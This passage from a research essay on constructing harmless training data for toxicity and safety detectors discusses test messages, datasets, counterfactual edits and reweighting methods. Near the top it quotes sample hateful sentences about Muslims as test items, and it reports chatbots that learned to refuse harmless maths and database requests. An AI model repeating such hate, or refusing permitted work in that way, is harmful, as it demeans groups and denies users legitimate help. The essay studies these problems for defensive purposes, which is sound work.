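| "i have two dogs . they are both smarter than you ." | Yes | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| "Most dogs need at least one long walk a day." | No | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| "You are clearly too stupid to look after a dog." | Yes | Pass | Flag | Flag |
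| "i go to mosque on fridays . what do you do for fun ?" | No | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| "i like hiking . muslims ruin every town . do you hike ?" | Yes | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| "Many Muslims fast from dawn to sunset during Ramadan." | No | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| "Muslims should not be allowed to teach in schools." | Yes | Flag | Flag | Flag |

Detectors that rely on topic and detectors that rely on style both misclassify the persona-style insult about dogs and the calm remark about Ramadan, so these sentences can show that a detector uses a shortcut but not which one. The other two sentences can show which, because only a detector that relies on style misclassifies the plain statement about walking dogs, and only one that relies on topic misclassifies the friendly line about going to mosque.

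Real detectors probably mix all three signals, so the auditor should compare raw outputs as well as verdicts. For example, a detector might give the first message a raw output of −2.5 and flag anything above zero. If religion adds 0.4, ordinary prose adds 3 and harm adds 2, it would pass all four persona-style messages and flag the other four, exactly like the style detector, even though harm affects its output five times as much as topic does. On a forum where everyone writes ordinary prose, raising the threshold from 0 to 1.7 would correct all its errors on messages like these. No single threshold would work on a forum that mixes the two styles.

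One set of eight messages proves very little. The auditor would need a few hundred sets by several writers, with labels checked by people who don't know what the test is for. If switching a harmless message to ordinary prose turned a pass into a flag in 20 of 200 sets and never did the reverse, the true rate would probably lie between about 6% and 14%. The sets should also cover illness, politics and other subjects that don't involve the name of a group. Otherwise, a reaction to the word "Muslim" could be mistaken for a general reliance on topic.

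If style matters, the auditor can change one part of it at a time. Restoring capitals and removing the spaces before punctuation marks would show whether the detector has learned only ConvAI2's formatting. If the scores hardly change, the auditor can next vary the short statements about oneself and the friendly question at the end.

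## How can the harmless class be built so that detectors generalise?

The best-supported approach is to take harmless and harmful examples from the same places, so that little except harm separates them. Changing how the detector trains can also help, but it can't make up for harmless examples that nobody collected. The main options differ in what they match and what they cost:

| Remedy | What the two classes share | Main cost |
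|---|---|---|
| Keep chit-chat | A rough format | Almost nothing |
| Label safe and unsafe replies on the same subjects | Subject and often source | Several labels per reply |
| Rewrite harmful text as harmless | Subject and most words | Careful editing and checking |
| Write hard negatives | Alarming words or subjects | Trained writers and checking |
| Change the training | Nothing new | Often, labels for the groups that matter |

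### When chit-chat is good enough

If the harmful class consists of short, informal messages and every harmless example is a Wikipedia comment, a detector could learn that informality is a sign of harm and flag "hi how are you?" Adding chit-chat from ConvAI2 to the harmless class penalises that particular mistake during training.

The 2019 project created this risk when it paid people to write thousands of offensive chat messages. Its first detector, trained only on Wikipedia comments, rarely flagged ConvAI2 lines. So a detector doesn't always need chit-chat in its harmless class to avoid flagging friendly talk, but it probably does once its harmful class is full of chat.

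Chit-chat from ConvAI2 is also free and only needs checking. It suits a product whose users mostly make small talk, because the harmless class then resembles the real traffic.

But even a small share of harmless messages that aren't chit-chat can greatly reduce precision. The imaginary detector that recognises only chit-chat had a precision of 0.75 when every harmless message was chit-chat. If 2% of the harmless messages are about something else, such as a funeral or an election, its precision drops to about 0.5. At 10%, it drops to 0.22.

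Chit-chat also does not help a detector catch insults that sound like small talk, so it makes more sense as one part of the harmless class than as the whole.

### Safe and unsafe replies on the same subjects

DiaSafety, the dataset by Sun and colleagues in which every reply seems safe by itself, has safe and unsafe replies for each of five risks:

| Risk | Safe replies | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
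| Offending the user | 643 | 878 |
| Ignoring a danger to the user's health | 1,000 | 940 |
| Giving medical advice without qualifications | 1,674 | 937 |
| Agreeing with something toxic | 1,765 | 1,445 |
| Expressing a biased opinion | 1,229 | 981 |
| Total | 6,311 | 5,181 |

A detector can't simply treat talk of depression as harmful in this dataset, because some replies to depressed users are safe. Most of the message pairs come from Reddit, and the rest from existing datasets and chatbots. The team removed openly toxic replies with an automatic detector, and workers confirmed that the remaining ones were safe on their own. For three of the risks, workers then judged each reply together with the message before it. For medical advice and agreement, software assigned the labels, which matched human judgments in 92% to 93% of the cases checked.

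Existing tools did badly on the test set:

| Detector | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, reply only | 6.3% | 3.3% | 40.8 |
| Perspective API, with the previous message | 62.3% | 45.1% | 58.3 |
| 2019 detector for conversations | 55.9% | 37.3% | 59.3 |
| Detector trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 58.3% | 25.5% | 66.5 |
| Detector trained on DiaSafety | 85.8% | 14.1% | 85.7 |

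Random guessing scores 50.8. The 2019 detector flagged 37% of the safe replies, while related detectors that take a single message as input flagged 1% to 3% of ConvAI2 lines. Training on chit-chat hadn't taught it to recognise harmless replies in difficult conversations. However, its input also included the previous message, so it may have flagged some replies because of toxic language there.

Sun and colleagues also tried using a detector of medical topics for the medical replies. This raised the overall share of unsafe replies caught from 58% to 75%, but it also raised the share of safe replies flagged from 25% to 49%. The false alarms included replies like "maybe you should see a doctor", which are about medicine but sensible.

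The matching in DiaSafety is incomplete. Some candidates for safe replies about mental health came from a collection of empathetic responses, and some candidates for unsafe medical replies came from a dataset of medical consultations, so source cues can still reveal some labels. A classifier given only the replies, without the messages before them, reached an average F1 of 70.6 across the safe class and the five risks, and 90.9 for medical advice. With context, the average was 84.0.

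Sun and colleagues worried that a single model would rely on topic and style, so they trained a separate classifier for each risk. This raised the average F1 from 80.8 to 84.0. Labelling was also difficult, with agreement between workers at 0.50 out of 1 for offending the user and only 0.24 for ignoring a danger to health.

Taking both classes from the same conversations, as Bot-Adversarial Dialogue does, avoids most problems with separate sources. To find enough harm in ordinary conversations, *Just Say No* used a classifier to select half of its 2,000 Reddit threads, each ending in a comment rated at least 70% likely to be offensive. The other half are random, which matters because the selected threads leave out whatever the classifier misses.

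### Harmless rewrites of harmful text

Rewriting harmful examples as harmless ones matches the classes more closely. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* for chatbots that learn to refuse harmful requests. A chatbot trained to refuse help with breaking into a filing cabinet may also start refusing harmless questions about filing cabinets. The team had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful training requests, so the break-in request became a question about getting documents from the cabinet "legally and securely". If GPT-4o refused to answer its own rewrite, the team had it write another.

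They then trained chatbots to refuse the harmful requests and answer harmless ones, using either 248 rewrites or about 22,000 Alpaca instructions as the harmless examples. These are the results for a version of Llama 3 without safety training:

| | Before training | With Alpaca | With rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
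| General instructions refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

With Alpaca as the harmless class, the chatbot refused nearly all the maths problems. It did far better with the rewrites, using about a ninetieth as many examples, but it also answered more harmful requests. When the team used reinforcement learning instead, the chatbot trained with Alpaca refused none of the maths problems. Rewrites still reduced refusals on OR-Bench from 98.5% to 57.1%, but they raised the share of harmful requests answered from 8.2% to 25.3%.

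A close match seems to matter. When GPT-4o dropped one detail from each rewrite, refusals of general instructions rose from 21% to 55%. When it could drop any number of details, they rose to 60%. The study tested chatbots rather than detectors and counted refusals by searching for phrases like "Sorry, I cannot", so its results are only indirect evidence about toxicity detection.

The direct evidence is more mixed. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, trained BERT detectors with and without human edits that flip a text's label. They tested them on tweets that mention gender or identity groups and on HateCheck:

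| Test | False alarms without edits | False alarms with edits | Misses without edits | Misses with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

Macro F1 rose in all four tests, but false alarms also rose in three of them. The rise in false alarms is strange for sexism, because every added example was a sexist text edited to be harmless.

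The kind of edit may explain this. Removing the word "women" is an easy way to make a sexist sentence harmless. But then only the harmful version mentions women, so the edit strengthens the link between mentioning women and harm that it was meant to remove. In the HateCheck tests, detectors trained only on edits to gender or identity words had the highest false-alarm rates. Mixing these with other edits, such as adding a negation, reduced false alarms for hate speech without lowering F1. An editor should therefore keep the group's name and change what the text says about it.

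Rewrites can also add new cues. If many harmless versions contain "legally" or "securely", a detector could learn to associate those words with harmlessness, and attackers could add them to harmful requests. This shortcut would be less useful if dataset builders also edited harmless texts into harmful ones and included these words in some of the harmful versions.

### Hard negatives written by people

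*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest test of human-written hard negatives. It adapted the 2019 loop to hate speech, but had writers try to cause false alarms as well as misses. The first detector, trained on 468,928 texts from 11 public datasets, wrongly flagged 65% of the harmless entries in the first round.

After four rounds, the dataset had 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. From the second round on, half the entries, about 15,000 in total, were edits of the other half. Writers might change the target from black people to the local council, praise a group instead of attacking it, or quote hate to criticise it. In the last round, they also looked for difficult harmless material, such as neutral discussions of a group.

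Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first detector to 95% for the fourth, which had trained on the first three rounds. The second detector had trained on only the first round, which was 65% hateful and contained no edits. It correctly classified 91% of HateCheck's hateful cases but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than the first detector did, so adversarial writing alone doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms. The fourth detector correctly classified 95% of the hateful cases and 93% of the harmless ones. The later rounds had both edits and nearly equal classes, and either could explain the improvement.

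HateCheck probably overstates how good these detectors are, because the second-round instructions to writers targeted many of the weaknesses it tests. The fourth detector's macro F1 on the project's own fourth-round test was only 76.0, about one point above the third's.

The writers also left cues of their own. Vidgen and colleagues banned templates because some writers reused one sentence with different group names, which made the label easy to learn. Performance also fell substantially on text by writers whose work wasn't in the training data, so the team took about half of each test set from such writers.

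This approach is expensive. The project paid 20 trained writers £16 an hour to work flexible hours over four months, and it also needed expert reviewers and a detector that could respond while people typed.

### Hard negatives written by models

Language models can write such examples more cheaply than people can. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human edits with edits by ChatGPT and two weaker models, using training sets of equal size. ChatGPT's edits were the best of the automatic ones, and detectors trained on them did nearly as well on other datasets as detectors trained on human edits. For sexism, a mixture of human and automatic edits worked best.

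Label errors were common. Two of the researchers checked 100 of ChatGPT's edits on each subject and found that 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits hadn't flipped the label. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so these rates are probably out of date, but the labels still need checking.

Better models won't necessarily solve the problem of a recognisable style. ChatGPT changed an average of 14.5 tokens in each hate speech example, while people changed 6.7. Its edits were easier for a detector to learn, which the researchers took as a sign that they weren't ambiguous enough. The edits may also have had a recognisable style. If a model writes the harmless examples but not the harmful ones, a detector can learn that polished, model-like prose is safe.

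The same model can write or rephrase both classes, so that its style no longer predicts the label. This is harder for the harmful class, because models often refuse to write it. Adding human writing also helps, as long as people write examples for both classes.

Automatic filtering can remove the most useful examples. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes FakeHarm, a set of model-written prompts that look dangerous but aren't. Its 18 types include words with two meanings, historical discussion, satire and political metaphors. The project discards any prompt that WildGuard labels harmful, and then any prompt that the chatbot it is training doesn't answer properly. This removes harmful prompts, but also harmless ones that WildGuard mislabels or the chatbot fails to answer properly, and training on those could correct the mistakes. For a detector's training set, having people check the rejected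 prompts would be better.

### Giving rare groups more weight

If some useful examples are already in the data but rare, training can make them count for more. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, looks for the detector h whose worst group does as well as possible:

min over h of max over G of R_G(h)

Here R_G(h) is the detector's average penalty on group G. Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all examples, which a small group hardly affects.

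Suppose the data contain 20,000 harmless chit-chat lines, 400 other harmless messages, 300 harmful messages that look like chit-chat and 2,100 that don't. A detector could learn the shortcut that chit-chat is harmless and everything else is harmful, because only the second and third groups contradict it, and they make up just 3% of the examples. Giving all four groups equal weight would raise that share to 50%, and each of the 400 other harmless messages would count as much as 50 chit-chat lines. But the detector might then memorise those 400 messages, and weighting couldn't help if the group had no examples.

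Group DRO also requires someone to know which groups matter. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, tested what happens when developers know only one of them. They used CivilComments and measured accuracy in the worst of all the identity groups:

| Method | Only "Black" known | Only "LGBTQ" known | Only "Muslim" known |
|---|---|---|---|
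| Ordinary training | 48.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| Group DRO | 66.7% | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 66.5% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| MARLA (their own method) | 66.1% | 66.8% | 65.2% |

Even partial knowledge helped a lot, and average accuracy fell by only about two to three points. But there is no guarantee for groups that developers overlook. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that, for at least one group in any such division, leaving it out means that some solution that is optimal for the remaining groups does worse than ordinary training on the missing group, unless ordinary training was already optimal for those remaining groups. Balancing a dataset by religion and ethnicity could therefore still make the detector worse on a dialect.

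### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), assumes that the network has already learned useful features but weights them badly. Developers train the detector normally, then freeze everything except the last layer and refit that layer on a balanced set. The last layer computes the raw output z = w · e(x) + b from the network's features e(x), so only w and b are refitted, which takes very little computing.

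The choice of what to balance makes a large difference. When Li and colleagues balanced only the harmful and harmless classes, accuracy on the worst-performing CivilComments group rose from 53.3% to 58.1%. In a similar test by Gourabathina and colleagues, it rose only from 63.2% to 64.4%, and average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.7%. Balancing the groups identified with UNMASK improved BERT by almost 13 points.

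MARLA doesn't require group labels. It gives each example in a held-out set a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the detector gave the correct label and γ controls how much mistakes count. It then finds the few directions, V, in which the features of the heavily weighted examples vary most. Finally, it learns a small correction A to the outputs:

new output = old output + AᵀVᵀe(x)

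Without any group labels, MARLA raised accuracy in the worst-performing CivilComments group from 63.2% to 71.6% and average accuracy from 85.4% to 91.4%. Some of the gain in average accuracy may reflect a weak baseline, since ordinary training averaged 92.3% in the partial-knowledge experiment.

Both methods depend on the features the network has already learned. If chit-chat was the only harmless text in training, those features may not represent harm well enough for a new last layer to use. The correction data must also include the kinds of text the detector gets wrong.

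### Comparing how probable a text is under each class

An ordinary detector learns the probability of a label given a text. A generative classifier learns how probable the text is given each label, and then applies Bayes' rule. It chooses the label y with the largest value of

log p(x | y) + log p(y), where log p(x | y) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y)

In their text experiments, Li and colleagues train a language model with a label token at the start of each text. To classify a new text, they run the model once with each label and compare how well it predicts the words. The model has to predict the whole text, so it can't stop learning once a shortcut gives it the right label.

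On CivilComments, this method reached 61.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 53.3% for ordinary training, but average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. When Li and colleagues kept the network the same and changed only what it learned to predict, worst-group accuracy rose from 35.7% to 61.4%. They trained all these models from scratch, so the results don't show whether the method would improve a detector built on a strong pretrained model. Running the model once per label also takes more compute.

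The method probably would not fix a harmless class made only of chit-chat, because it models the whole text, including its style. Suppose a harmless remark about tax law has a log probability of −60 under the harmless class and −52 under the harmful class, because its style is unlike ConvAI2. If 10% of messages are harmful, the log odds of harm are 8 + log(0.1/0.9), or about 5.8, and the classifier gives a 99.7% probability that the remark is harmful.

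The paper's theory supports the same conclusion. In a simplified setting, the generative method did better when the proper feature was consistent within each class. When Li and colleagues made that feature much noisier, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and shifted data. Harm takes many forms, while the style of ConvAI2 is very consistent, so the generative method may be poorly suited to this case.

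### The ratio of classes and the threshold

No single ratio of harmless to harmful examples is best. More harmless text usually means fewer false alarms but more misses, as the Wikipedia experiment on class sizes found. Varying the harmless text matters more than reaching a nine-to-one ratio by adding more of the same small talk.

Developers can also change the effective ratio by weighting the classes, as *Just Say No* did for labels showing whether a reply agrees with an earlier comment. One version multiplies the penalty by (1 − β)/(1 − βⁿ), where n is the number of examples in the class and β is 0.9999. This assumes that extra examples of a common class add less and less information. With the 2019 class sizes of 21,600 and 2,400, each harmful example would count about 4.1 times as much as a harmless one, while giving the two classes equal total weight would take nine times.

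The proportion of harmful examples in training affects the detector's scores, so the threshold has to be set for the proportion in live traffic. If half the training examples are harmful but only 1% of live messages are, a well-calibrated score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of about 0.01, and a message needs a score of 0.99 before it is as likely to be harmful as not. This correction works only if the mix of texts within each class is the same in training and live use. That condition fails when the harmless class is chit-chat in training but includes every kind of harmless message in live use.

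It is therefore safer to set the threshold on a random, labelled sample of live messages. Suppose 1% of 10,000 messages are harmful and the detector catches 80 of the 100. To keep precision at 0.5 or above, it can flag at most 80 of the 9,900 harmless messages, or about 0.8%. With 5,000 harmless messages, developers could estimate a rate near 0.8% to within roughly a quarter of a percentage point. But the random sample would contain only about 50 harmful messages, so they need a separate harmful sample to measure misses.

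### A dataset to build

For a general chatbot, a reasonable training set might have 20,000 messages, each with the conversation before it. The sizes are only a guide:

| Source | Harmless | Harmful | How to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's conversations | 5,000 | 2,000 | Half from random conversations, half from ones likely to contain harm |
| Edited pairs | 3,000 | 3,000 | Edit in both directions and keep the names of groups |
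| Hard examples | 2,000 | 2,000 | Writers try to cause both false alarms and misses |
| Small talk | 2,000 | 1,000 | The same writers continue ConvAI2 conversations in harmless and harmful ways |

The same people write the harmless and the harmful small talk, unlike in the 2019 conversation data, so a detector can't infer the label from their style.

The share of harmful messages still varies between sources, so a detector could use a message's source to help predict whether it is harmful. Weighting the messages can bring the share to 40% in every source. In the chatbot's conversations, for example, each harmful message would have a weight of 1.4 and each harmless one a weight of 0.84.

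Dataset builders should format all the text the same way, have at least three people label each message, and record where the labellers disagree. They should also check that both classes cover politics, religion, illness, different dialects and objections to abuse. If a subject or group name still appears mostly in one class, they can remove topics or add harmless sentences, as the Wikipedia projects did.

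For testing, developers should set aside all messages from some of the writers and one entire source of harmless text. They also need two random samples of about 5,000 live messages, one for choosing the threshold and one for checking it. Both messages in an edited pair should go in the same split, whether training or test. Otherwise, the detector will have trained on a near-copy of the test message with the opposite label.
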